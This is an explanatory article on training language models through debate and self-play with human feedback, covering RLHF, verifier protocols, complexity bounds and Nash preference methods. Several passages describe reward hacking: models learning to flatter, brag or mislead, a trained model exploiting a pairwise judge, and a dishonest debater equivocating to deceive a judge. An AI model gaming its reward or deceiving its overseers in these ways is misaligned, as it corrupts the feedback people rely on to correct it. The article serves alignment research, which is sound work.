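# Self-play training of language models with human feedback, and why it needs a verifier that checks only small pieces of a computation

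## Human feedback, self-play and the cost of judging long work

Self-play training with human feedback is a proposed way of training language models to do work that is too long for people to check in full. In this game, one model gives an answer and defends it, and another disputes it. Human judgement decides the winner, which training then rewards. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic form of the game and named it debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced versions in which a person judges only a small piece of the work, however long the whole is. The approach combines learning from human ratings, which helped shape ChatGPT, with self-play, which produced superhuman Go programs.

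### Learning from human ratings

A language model starts out by learning to predict the next word of internet text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, so developers add further training. Much of it is reinforcement learning. The model tries something and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts language with games, where a win can count as a positive reward and a loss as a negative one. Nobody has a comparable formula for a helpful or honest answer.

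Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from people's comparisons of a model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers to prompts (the text a user sends), and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The model then gave several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the language model was trained to get higher scores. No person rated answers in this step. People preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

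RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside instruction tuning, which teaches the model the form of a good answer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward. Verifiable rewards suit a mathematics problem with a known final answer. When no program can check the work, developers can replace the human raters with a language model judge, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at between $1 and more than $10, and that of an AI label at less than a cent.

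Both methods train a model against an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the stand-in's errors instead of doing the task well. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, explains it statistically. Let u(x, y) be the true worth of answer y to prompt x, and let r̂(x, y) be the reward model's estimate, so that r̂ = u + ε, where ε is the error. Training favours answers with a high r̂, which may come from a high u or only from a high ε. The estimate can be accurate on average over the answers that people rated and still fail as a target, because training moves the model towards answers where ε is large and positive. The model's answers also drift away from the kind that people rated, so the accuracy measured on rated answers no longer applies.

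Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that in practice the model may learn to flatter the user, brag or mislead. They add that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. People are in the weaker judge's position when they supervise a model more capable than themselves.

### Why self-play worked for Go

In self-play, a model improves by playing a game against a copy of itself or against a second model that trains alongside it. The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They gave it the rules but no human games. It began with random moves and played both sides of every game. At the end of each game, the rules determined the score, and the training data recorded +1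 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then taught the program's neural network to predict the winner from each position and to choose moves closer to those that a longer search had picked.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days of training, then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to copy the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was playing better than it within the first day of training.

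No human player could have told AlphaGo Zero which move to make at that level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that self-play could carry its successor, AlphaZero, past all human players because it is computationally easy to tell who has won a finished game. A novice can count the score, but judging a single move in the middle of a game takes someone about as strong as the program. Each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games needed a verdict, which took very little computation to produce from the rules. Winning under the rules of Go is the goal itself, so the verdicts had no errors for the program to exploit, and ε is zero.

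### A contract has no final score

A contract, a research plan or a large program has no obvious equivalent of a game's final score. Developers can run a program against tests, but the tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. The flaws in a research plan may appear only after years of work. Kenton and colleagues say that training has no ground truth to draw on for tasks such as summarizing long documents, doing open-ended research and making trade-offs between values.

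Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the drafting of laws and contracts as their motivating example. Every passage of such a document has to be right, which depends on how people, and ultimately courts, will read it. Even a single character can matter, and they point to misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. Bloomberg Law's *Oakhurst Dairy's $5M Settlement Driven by Grammar Rules* (2018) describes a case involving a missing comma, in which a dairy in Maine paid $5 million to 127 drivers who had claimed overtime. State law exempted several kinds of food work from overtime pay, ending with "packing for shipment or distribution". Without a comma after "shipment", the phrase can be read as covering only packing, so the exemption does not clearly cover people who only drive.

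A Canadian dispute better illustrates what judging one clause can involve. The cable company Rogers had a contract with the telephone company Aliant for the use of utility poles. Section 8.1 kept the contract in force for five years "and thereafter for successive five (5) year terms, unless and until terminated" by either side on one year's notice. Aliant gave notice in the middle of the first term. The telecommunications regulator, CRTC (2006), held that the comma before "unless" made the notice phrase apply to the first five years as well, so either side could leave at any time. Rogers asked for a review and produced the French version of the standard agreement, which required notice a year before the contract expired. Thirteen months after the first decision, CRTC (2007) ruled instead that notice without cause could end the contract only at the end of a term.

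The sums in this case were smaller than usually reported. A Rogers executive later put the extra cost at about C$700,000, according to Cartt.ca's *It's not a $2 million comma after all*. Early reports gave higher figures, from C$1 million in the newspaper article *The Comma That Costs 1 Million Dollars (Canadian)* (2006) to more than C$2 million elsewhere. The effort of judging matters more here than the money. An expert body held two proceedings on one sentence of the 14-page contract and reached opposite answers, and no calculation on the text alone would have settled the question.

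### What it costs to read everything

Suppose a developer trains a model to write 2,000-sentence contracts, training uses 100,000 contracts, and an expert needs one minute to check a sentence. Checking one contract takes about 33 hours. Checking all of them takes 200 million minutes, or roughly 1,670 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. If the expert instead checks only one disputed sentence per contract, the job takes 100,000 minutes, or ten months of work for one person.

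| What the expert checks in each contract | Total for 100,000 contracts of 2,000 sentences | Total if the contracts are twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence, one minute each | about 1,670 working years | about 3,330 working years |
| One disputed sentence, for one minute | about 10 months | about 10 months |
| One disputed sentence, for one hour | 50 working years | 50 working years |

One minute is too little for a clause like section 8.1, because settling it requires looking at the rest of the agreement and its history. But even if the expert spent an hour on each disputed sentence, the total would be about a thirtieth of the time full reading would take. The gap widens with longer contracts because full reading takes more time, while the time to check one sentence stays the same.

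A reward model would reduce the first figure because people would rate only a sample of the contracts, but even that could take years. If each of the 33,000 prompts in the InstructGPT rankings had asked for a contract of this size, the 40 contractors would have needed almost 14 years of full-time work to read one answer to each prompt, and a ranking requires at least two. The reward model would also have to learn from labels that may depend on one comma in 2,000 sentences, and training could exploit whatever it failed to learn. An AI judge that reads whole contracts costs little, but training could exploit its mistakes too.

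### Two models arguing before a human

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed turning such tasks into a game that ends with a winner, much as Go does. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human decides which model said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one model's gain is the other's loss.

Their example is a debate between two models, Alice and Bob, about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A person who stopped after Bob's first answer would have missed the passport problem, and one who stopped after Alice's reply would not have known about the faster service. The exchange ends when one side has nothing to say that it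 expects to change the human's mind. Each model picks the point on which it thinks the other is weakest instead of listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali, so the human follows a single line of argument out of a very large number of possible ones.

Irving and colleagues compare judging a debate with watching two professionals play Go. The best opening move depends on all the games that could follow, which are far too many to examine, but one game between strong players gives some evidence of which move is best. When an answer is too long to show, such as a 100-page report, they let the models reveal small parts of it during the debate. To save human time, they suggest training a reward model on the verdicts. They expected this to need less data than training the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

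The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. "AI safety via debate" says that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting, and reports a small one with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying player each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The players chose pixels by computer search, exchanged no words and could not misreport a pixel. The experiment therefore supports the idea that opponents can select good evidence for a limited judge, but it has little bearing on arguments in ordinary language.

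In this first design the human still sees the whole debate. In slides for a 2024 conference, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list the number of human judgements a debate needs among the problems that earlier theory had left open, and ask for tight limits on it. In their own model, Alice gives and defends an answer, and Bob disputes it. The transcript is the full step-by-step written record of a computation or argument. For a contract, it could hold the clauses and the reasons each one does what the client wants. The oracle is a black box that answers questions without showing how. It stands for human judgement, for instance on whether a clause lets either side leave early. The verifier is the procedure that decides who won, like the scoring rules of Go. It reads parts of the exchange and questions a judge, the person or model whose answers it relies on.

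In debate theory, the verifier follows a fixed rule and queries the judge about single steps. The two are easy to confuse because one model does both jobs in most experiments. When Kenton and colleagues trained models by debate, their judge model read Alice's whole visible solution and Bob's critique, and chose the winner itself. Debate reduced reward hacking there, but it did not reduce how much the judge had to read.

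Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted the number of questions put to the human to stay constant as the work grows, so that a rater could supply the training feedback for an entire contract after seeing a small, fixed number of its sentences. They prove that this is possible under certain assumptions. The problem is to minimise how much the human checks while ensuring that the reward still favours correct work, since a verifier that approved every contract unread would require no checking but would reward good and bad drafting equally.

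## The training loop: two models and one human verdict

In debate training, each game ends with a verdict that sets the reward for both models. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. Alice receives a programming task and submits a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program). Bob reviews the code and claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing step by step what it does with that input. Bob picks out a step that calls a library (ready-made code from elsewhere) and disputes Alice's account of how the library behaves. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person can quickly check which version is in use, and so decide the game without understanding the whole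 pull request.

### One training step

Whatever the task, a training step has the same parts:

1. The developer draws a question x at random from a collection of training questions.
2. Alice answers it.
3. Bob disputes the answer, and the two may exchange further messages.
4. The verifier applies the rules of the protocol, puts its questions to the judge and names the winner.
5. Alice receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and Bob receives 1 − r.
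6. The training algorithm adjusts both players so that moves with high rewards become more likely.

With a single verdict, r is 1 or 0. Kenton and colleagues ran their judge model eight times on each exchange and set r to the share of votes for Alice, so six votes gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. An answer that wins all eight votes gets a higher reward than one that wins narrowly. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give Alice a reward of V and Bob −V, where V lies between −1 and 1. Setting r = (1 + V)/2 converts one scale into the other without changing the best strategies, because r rises whenever V does.

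One model can play both Alice and Bob. Kenton and colleagues used a single set of weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) and told the model in the prompt which role to play. Games in both roles changed the shared weights. Sharing halves the memory needed for weights, but learning one role may interfere with learning the other.

Longer exchanges make it harder to tell which message led to the reward. Kenton and colleagues handle this by choosing one turn at random. The model plays the earlier turns once, then writes several alternative messages for the chosen turn, and the exchange continues from each alternative to a separate verdict. Training uses only the messages at the chosen turn. Since they all respond to the same earlier exchange, their rewards can be compared directly.

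In these experiments, the judge model performed step 4. It read the whole exchange instead of the single steps used in the theory, and it stayed unchanged throughout training.

### Why the rewards are opposed

Because Alice and Bob have opposed rewards, Bob gains from every flaw it can demonstrate, and Alice's best protection is to give answers without such flaws. If both received r, they would do best by convincing the judge of whatever Alice had answered, and Bob would lose reward by revealing a mistake. Irving and colleagues add that the opponents give each other a natural curriculum. At first Alice only has to beat a weak Bob, and as each player improves, the other's task gets harder.

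The players earn nothing extra for agreeing. If Bob and the verifier both accept Alice's answer, Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 0. Kenton and colleagues saw how strong Bob's incentive to disagree is when they prompted him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, and he learned the same fault-finding behaviour as a Bob prompted to make the strongest case against Alice. In preliminary runs, the team also allowed draws, but this did no better than training without a critic.

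Because the players' rewards are opposed, Bob can also earn reward by defeating a correct answer. The 2018 design reduces this problem by letting both players choose their answers. They may give the same answer and compete only over who supports it better, so neither has to defend a falsehood. If Bob must always dispute Alice's answer, Bob has no honest way to win when it is correct. The verifier must therefore reliably reject Bob's bad objections as well as Alice's bad answers.

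### Who asks people and who predicts them

While drafting a contract, Alice has to know how people would read each clause. Bob needs the same knowledge to find a clause they would reject. In the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let both of them query the oracle, as the verifier does. The oracle covers human judgement and other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings.

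In training, when Alice or Bob queries the oracle about human judgement, the model predicts what a person would say, using what it learned in pretraining and in earlier games. When the verifier queries the oracle, a real person answers. If training takes N games and the verifier makes q queries in each, people answer Nq questions. For a given number of games, this total does not depend on the length of the models' work, as long as the protocol keeps q fixed.

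In the earlier example of 100,000 contracts with 2,000 sentences each, suppose Alice makes one prediction per sentence while drafting and Bob makes one per sentence while checking. Together they make 400 million predictions. If q = 1, people answer 100,000 questions. If the contracts are twice as long, the models make 800 million predictions and people still answer 100,000 questions.

The saving depends on how well the models predict people. If Bob wrongly expects a lawyer to reject a clause, it disputes a sound clause and loses. If it wrongly expects the lawyer to accept a bad one, it doesn't challenge the flaw, and Alice is rewarded for it. Human answers can correct such mistakes over time, but in each game people answer only the disputed point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes models can simulate human judgement very accurately, which may overestimate them.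 They leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

The total still grows with the number of games. A developer could reduce it by training a reward model on people's answers to the verifier's questions and having the model answer most of the later questions. The model would only have to judge single steps, not whole contracts, but its errors would affect the verdicts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the oracle to be flawed in practice, partly for this reason.

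### After training

Once the models are in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate, but without asking a human to judge it. The user can trust Alice's output as long as Bob does not point out a flaw. In 2018, Irving and colleagues thought it enough to take the answer without running the debate, since training should already have made it honest. Running the debate takes more computation, but it gives some check on the particular answer the user is about to rely on.

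The check works only if Bob stays silent when Alice is right. But when Alice is about to win, Bob gets no reward for staying silent or for a failed objection, and it wins if its objection misleads the verifier. If Bob is trained only to maximise this reward, it may object to everything, and the user would then learn little from its objections. A small penalty for failed objections could discourage this.

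In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) propose continuing debate training while the system is in use. They consider an AI system that does research inside an AI company, and they worry that a system that was honest at the end of training might not stay honest. Continued training still needs judgements from people, or from models that simulate them. The plan also requires a setting in which a few mistakes do little damage. The most harm any single decision can do, multiplied by the delay before retraining can correct the system, must be small compared with everything at stake.

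### The debate game and its guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalize the incentives as a game, G(V, x), where V is the verifier and x is a yes-or-no question. For instance, x could be whether a given draft meets the client's instructions. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. A strategy for either player is any program that can query the oracle. The verifier outputs 1 if it accepts Alice's claim and 0 if it rejects it. Alice's expected payoff is the probability of acceptance, P[V = 1], and Bob's is 1 − P[V = 1].

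A protocol specifies an honest strategy for Alice and one for Bob. It has completeness c if, whenever the true answer is yes, an honest Alice gets the verifier to accept with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. It has soundness s if, whenever the true answer is no, an honest Bob keeps that probability at or below s, whatever Alice does. The definition requires c to be above 1/2 and s to be below it.

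The guarantee follows directly from the payoffs:

- If the answer is yes, an honest Alice receives P[V = 1] ≥ c against every Bob.
- If the answer is no, an honest Bob receives 1 − P[V = 1] ≥ 1 − s against every Alice.

The player on the correct side can therefore always secure more than half of the total payoff. It can do so with a feasible amount of computation, even if the opponent's computation is unlimited. When human answers never vary, the protocols achieve c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest player always wins. For answers that vary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, which gives these expected payoffs:

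| True answer | How the player on the correct side plays | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Alice plays honestly | at least 3/5 | at most 2/5 |
| Yes | Alice defends the claim badly | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| No | Bob plays honestly | at most 2/5 | at least 3/5 |
| No | Bob misses the flaw | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Suppose Alice can choose between defending a sound draft and a flawed one. Against an honest Bob, the flawed draft earns at most 2/5 on average, while the sound draft, honestly defended, earns at least 3/5. The advantage of choosing the sound draft may disappear if Bob is not yet good enough to find the flaw, so Bob has to learn alongside Alice.

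A single game can still reward the wrong side with a probability of up to 2/5. Over many games, the average rewards favour correct answers. A developer who wants a more reliable verdict on one question can repeat the debate and take the majority result. An honest player who wins each debate with probability 3/5 wins most of 11 debates about 75% of the time, and most of 101 debates about 98% of the time, though running 101 debates requires people to answer 101 times as many questions as running one.

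The guarantee also limits the outcomes training could settle on. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The player on the correct side can always secure 3/5 by playing honestly, so it must get at least that much in any equilibrium. This argument doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

### Self-play on whole answers

Another line of research also combines self-play with human judgement, but without a critic. Two models answer the same prompt, and the judge decides which answer is better. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, start by training a preference model. It takes a prompt and two complete answers, and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. Let π be a policy, meaning a model viewed as a rule for choosing answers, and let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability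 that people prefer an answer from π to one from a rival π′. Training looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The minimum finds the most successful rival to each policy, and the maximum picks the policy that does best against its most successful rival. That policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

The purpose is to represent preferences that no single score can express. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers and three equally large groups of people. Each group has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers answer 1 to answer 3, and the third prefers answer 3 to answer 2. Across the population, each of these preferences holds with probability 2/3, so they form a cycle. A policy that always gives answer 1 loses two thirds of its comparisons with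 a rival that always gives answer 2. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time and wins half of its comparisons against any rival. An ordinary reward model has to give each answer a score, so if one group is slightly smaller than the others, one answer scores slightly higher, and training can lead the policy to give only that answer.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this game needs only one model. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, samples several attempts from the model, compares them in pairs and rewards each one with the share of the others it beats. They tested it on continuous control tasks, not on text. One model is enough because the game is symmetric. Two identical players face the same choices and the same opponent, so they receive the same update and remain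 identical. Debate lacks this symmetry because defending an answer and disputing it are different tasks. Alice and Bob can share weights, but the model still has to learn both roles.

The symmetry also means that any policy wins exactly half of its comparisons against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 1/2, however good its answers are. If both contracts in a comparison contain the same bad clause, the preference between them doesn't reveal it. In the debate game, by contrast, Bob earns a reward for finding that clause, and the payoff the honest player can guarantee depends on whether Alice's claim is true.

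Later work has mostly made the preference game easier to train. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple self-play method converges, identifies a possible source of instability and adds a stabilising step. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) collects new comparisons between complete answers during training. *S-SPPO* (2026) traces a breakdown in training to judges' confident preferences between answers that mean practically the same thing, and corrects the training signal for those pairs.

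In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested Direct Nash Optimization, a method from 2024. In its practical form, a model writes several answers to each prompt, and a second AI model rates them alongside an answer from a stronger model. The first model then trains on pairs of answers whose ratings clearly differ. In runs made in 2024, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B raised its win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, after a correction for answer length. GPT-4o both rated the answers in training and judged the test, so part of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's particular preferences. Tsai and colleagues also note that the theory's guarantees do not apply to the practical method.

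### Judging whole answers gets harder with length

In all these methods, the judge has to assess complete answers. Checking one draft of a 2,000-sentence contract takes 33 hours, so a single preference between two drafts would take 66. In *GDPval* (2025), which compared AI and human work on professional tasks, experts needed more than an hour per comparison on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader was faster and cheaper, and agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

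Model judges often make more errors as the work gets longer. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested judges on records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided whether an agent had completed a task on a computer. On tasks of more than 16 steps, their accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed attempts they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, so they could not confirm that a long task had been done. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that one type of reward model generally missed more errors in longer answers, especially errors in the middle. A second type was less affected by length but better at finding errors near the end.

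The difficulty of judging a text can depend more on what the judge has to assess than on the text's length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human experts on texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens. Several judges agreed with the experts more often on scientific surveys of nearly 29,000 tokens than on medical reviews of fewer than 5,000.

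Kenton and colleagues tried comparing whole answers in a preliminary experiment on mathematics problems. Their judge saw two solutions and chose one. The chosen solution earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that saw a single solution, because the judge's choices depended on more than correctness. Unlike a critique from Bob, a rival solution does not point the judge to a possible mistake.

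## How a verifier can settle a long computation by checking one step

Judging a whole answer means finding possible mistakes and deciding whether they are real. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob searches for a mistake, and the verifier checks only the one he finds. To prove that such a small check can settle the whole answer, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the work as a computation, a list of small steps that each follow from earlier ones. Their simplest theorems assume that people always answer the same question the same way.

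### A task as a list of steps

Let M be a machine that follows written instructions. In the mathematics, M is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. For a language model, M is a set of instructions in ordinary language. M takes an input x of n bits, runs for T steps and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. At any step it can send the oracle a yes-or-no question of l bits and receive the answer. This counts as one step, however long a person would need to think. If M consults the oracle at almost every step, a developer who used people as the oracle would need about T human answers.

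Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The input is the existing scientific literature. The model's instructions are to search for studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement, so M queries the oracle about this for each study.

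The transcript has T entries, y₁ to y_T, where y_t is the bit that M writes at step t. The last entry is the answer, M(x). For a language model, the transcript is the text it produces while working. Let I(t) be the set of earlier entries that M reads to produce entry t. This set contains only a few entries for an ordinary step, but it can contain as many as l for a step that consults the oracle, because the question consists of earlier entries. Anyone who knows the instructions and the entries in I(t) can check entry t without reading anything else.

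The check is small only if I(t) is small, which depends on the task. If a question about one clause has to include the whole agreement, as it might for section 8.1 of the Rogers contract, then l is as large as the agreement, and the person answering has to read all of it. Alice can avoid this by first recording short conclusions about the other clauses, each of which Bob may dispute, and then relying on those conclusions.

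Besides completeness and soundness, a debate protocol has three measures of the resources it uses, (P, V, q). P is the time the honest players need, including the time to predict human answers. V is the verifier's time, and q is again the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle. In a doubly-efficient protocol, P is polynomial in n, meaning at most a fixed power of it. V grows at most linearly in n and l, and q grows more slowly than the work, ideally not at all. Bounds in the theorems hold up to a constant factor, so O(T log T) means at most a fixed multiple of T log T, and O(1) means a fixed number. All logarithms are base 2.

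### From unlimited to feasible players

Irving and colleagues had already proved in 2018 that a weak judge can settle very hard questions by debate. Their theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. They showed that for every such problem there is a judge that runs in polynomial time and a debate in which the player with the correct answer wins if both play optimally. The proof uses a known way of rewriting these problems as a game between two players, Alice and Bob. The answer is yes exactly when Alice has a move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has another move, and so on, until a quick calculation outputs 1. The moves and replies form the debate, and the judge runs the quick calculation.

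One example is counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. Alice states how many primes are in the whole range and how many are in its lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge checks whether it is prime. Apart from that one check, the judge only adds and subtracts.

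But Alice has to know the total at the start, and the best method Irving and colleagues cite for finding it takes about 2 to the power n/2 steps. With n = 200, a computer that performed a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years. This doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that both players have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offered their complexity results only as analogies and did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

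Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the older definition could count a protocol as a success even if the honest player had to search through every possible solution to win. They therefore allow the honest player little more than the time T that the task itself takes, while leaving the dishonest player unlimited. The oracle also lets them prove a limit on the number of human answers. In their comparison, the 2018 design needs an unlimited honest player and a number of human judgements that can grow as a power of T, while the new protocols need O(T log T) time for the honest player and a constant number of human judgements.

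The drawback is that the 2023 theorems cover only tasks that M can finish in a feasible number of steps. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, accordingly describe the class of problems they solve as more limited. Both designs still need two competing players. The 2018 theorem holds even when the computation can consult an oracle, whereas the best-known theorem about a single untrusted prover does not, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate*.

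### Halving the disputed stretch

The trick for counting primes also works on the steps of M. A configuration is a complete record of M's state between two steps: everything in its memory and its place in the instructions. Let S be the number of bits this takes. Alice claims that M, starting from x, reaches a configuration with the output 1 after T steps, and Bob denies it. The protocol then runs as follows:

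1. Alice states the configuration at the midpoint of the disputed stretch.
2. Bob says which half contains an error.
3. The players repeat this on the chosen half until one step is left.
4. The verifier checks that step, and asks the oracle if the step calls for it.

For T = 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰, the players need 20 rounds.

| Round | Disputed steps before the round | Disputed steps after it |
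|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 64 | 32 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 |

A computation twice as long would take 21 rounds.

Completeness is easy to prove. If M(x) = 1, Alice runs M once, records the computation and always states the true midpoint. Whichever halves Bob chooses, the players arrive at a correct step, and the verifier accepts it.

For soundness, suppose that M(x) = 0, so Alice's opening claim is false. Whatever midpoint Alice states, at least one of the two halves must be wrong, because if both were correct, the claim would be true. Bob can run M on each half to find a wrong one, and he chooses it. The disputed claim is therefore false in every later round. The final claim concerns a single step, and the verifier can see that the step is wrong.

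Bob reruns T steps in the first round, T/2 in the second, T/4 in the third and so on, for a total of less than 2T. Keeping track of M's position takes about log T bits at every step, so both players need O(T log T) time. The verifier reads about log T configurations of S bits each and queries the oracle at most once. Theorem 5.1 of the 2023 paper gives the protocol's bounds as (O(T log T), O(S log T), O(1)).

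The verifier has little to read if M uses little memory. With S = 1,000 bits and 20 rounds, it reads about 20,000 bits. But a model drafting a contract keeps the draft in memory. At 100 characters per sentence and 8 bits per character, a contract of 2,000 sentences takes up 1.6 million bits, and the verifier would read it about 20 times. A program could do this in an instant and still put only one question to a person, but a person who had to understand the configurations could not read them that fast.

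Computer scientists have long used the same search to settle disputes about ordinary programs. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a protocol by Canetti and colleagues for two parties who disagree about a program's result. A referee leads them through a binary search to the first step on which they differ, then runs that step. The parties exchange hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each configuration, so the referee never reads a full configuration. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one such protocol is used commercially to give competing parties an incentive to be truthful. The referee can run any step, so none of this needs human judgement. When only a person can judge the last step, Alice has to show that person the contents, because nobody can judge a clause from its hash.

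### Pointing to one entry of the transcript

The cross-examination protocol is simpler, and its cost does not depend on M's memory. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay that accompanies the 2023 paper, sets it out in three steps:

1. Alice writes out the whole transcript, including a predicted answer for every question to the oracle.
2. Bob names one location t where Alice has made a mistake, either by departing from the instructions or by mispredicting the oracle.
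3. The verifier reads entry t and the entries in I(t), and checks whether entry t follows from them, with at most one question to the oracle. If it does, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

Alice's last entry has to be 1, since a transcript that ends in 0 concedes the dispute.

If M(x) = 1, an honest Alice writes the true transcript, and every location that Bob could name passes the check. If M(x) = 0, the true transcript ends in 0 and Alice's ends in 1, so they differ somewhere. At the first difference, all the earlier entries are true, but Alice's entry does not follow from them. Bob finds this location by running M once and comparing the two transcripts. The verifier checks it and rejects Alice's claim. The protocol therefore has completeness 1 and soundness 0.

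Theorem 5.3 gives the bounds (O(T log T), O(l log T), O(1)), which no longer include S. The verifier reads at most about l entries and needs roughly log T bits to locate each one.

| | Halving | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Honest players' time | O(T log T) | O(T log T) |
| Verifier's time | O(S log T) | O(l log T) |
| Verifier's questions to the oracle | at most one | at most one |
| Exchanges between the players | log T | one |
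| What Alice writes | one configuration per round | the whole transcript |

Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate may be unrealistic in assuming two equally able models, one of them truthful. Both soundness proofs require somewhat less than equal ability. Bob needs O(T log T) time and accurate predictions of human answers, and can then defeat an Alice with unlimited computing power.

### What the separate copies are for

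The name "cross-examination" comes from another feature of the protocol, which lets the players and the verifier question separate copies of Alice and Bob that cannot communicate. The verifier may read selected parts of the exchange instead of all of it. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) introduced such questioning in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* after running debates between people on physics puzzles.

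In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement increases, or the ice together with the air, whose displacement stays the same. Only an increase in the total would make the water spill. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack, and the honest debater struggled to show this to the judge within a limit of 250 characters.

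Barnes and colleagues' remedy is to ask a copy of the debater from before the attack what the debater meant. This copy does not know which claim the opponent will challenge. If copies always give the same meaning, one of the claims is false, and the opponent can attack it. If they give different meanings, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

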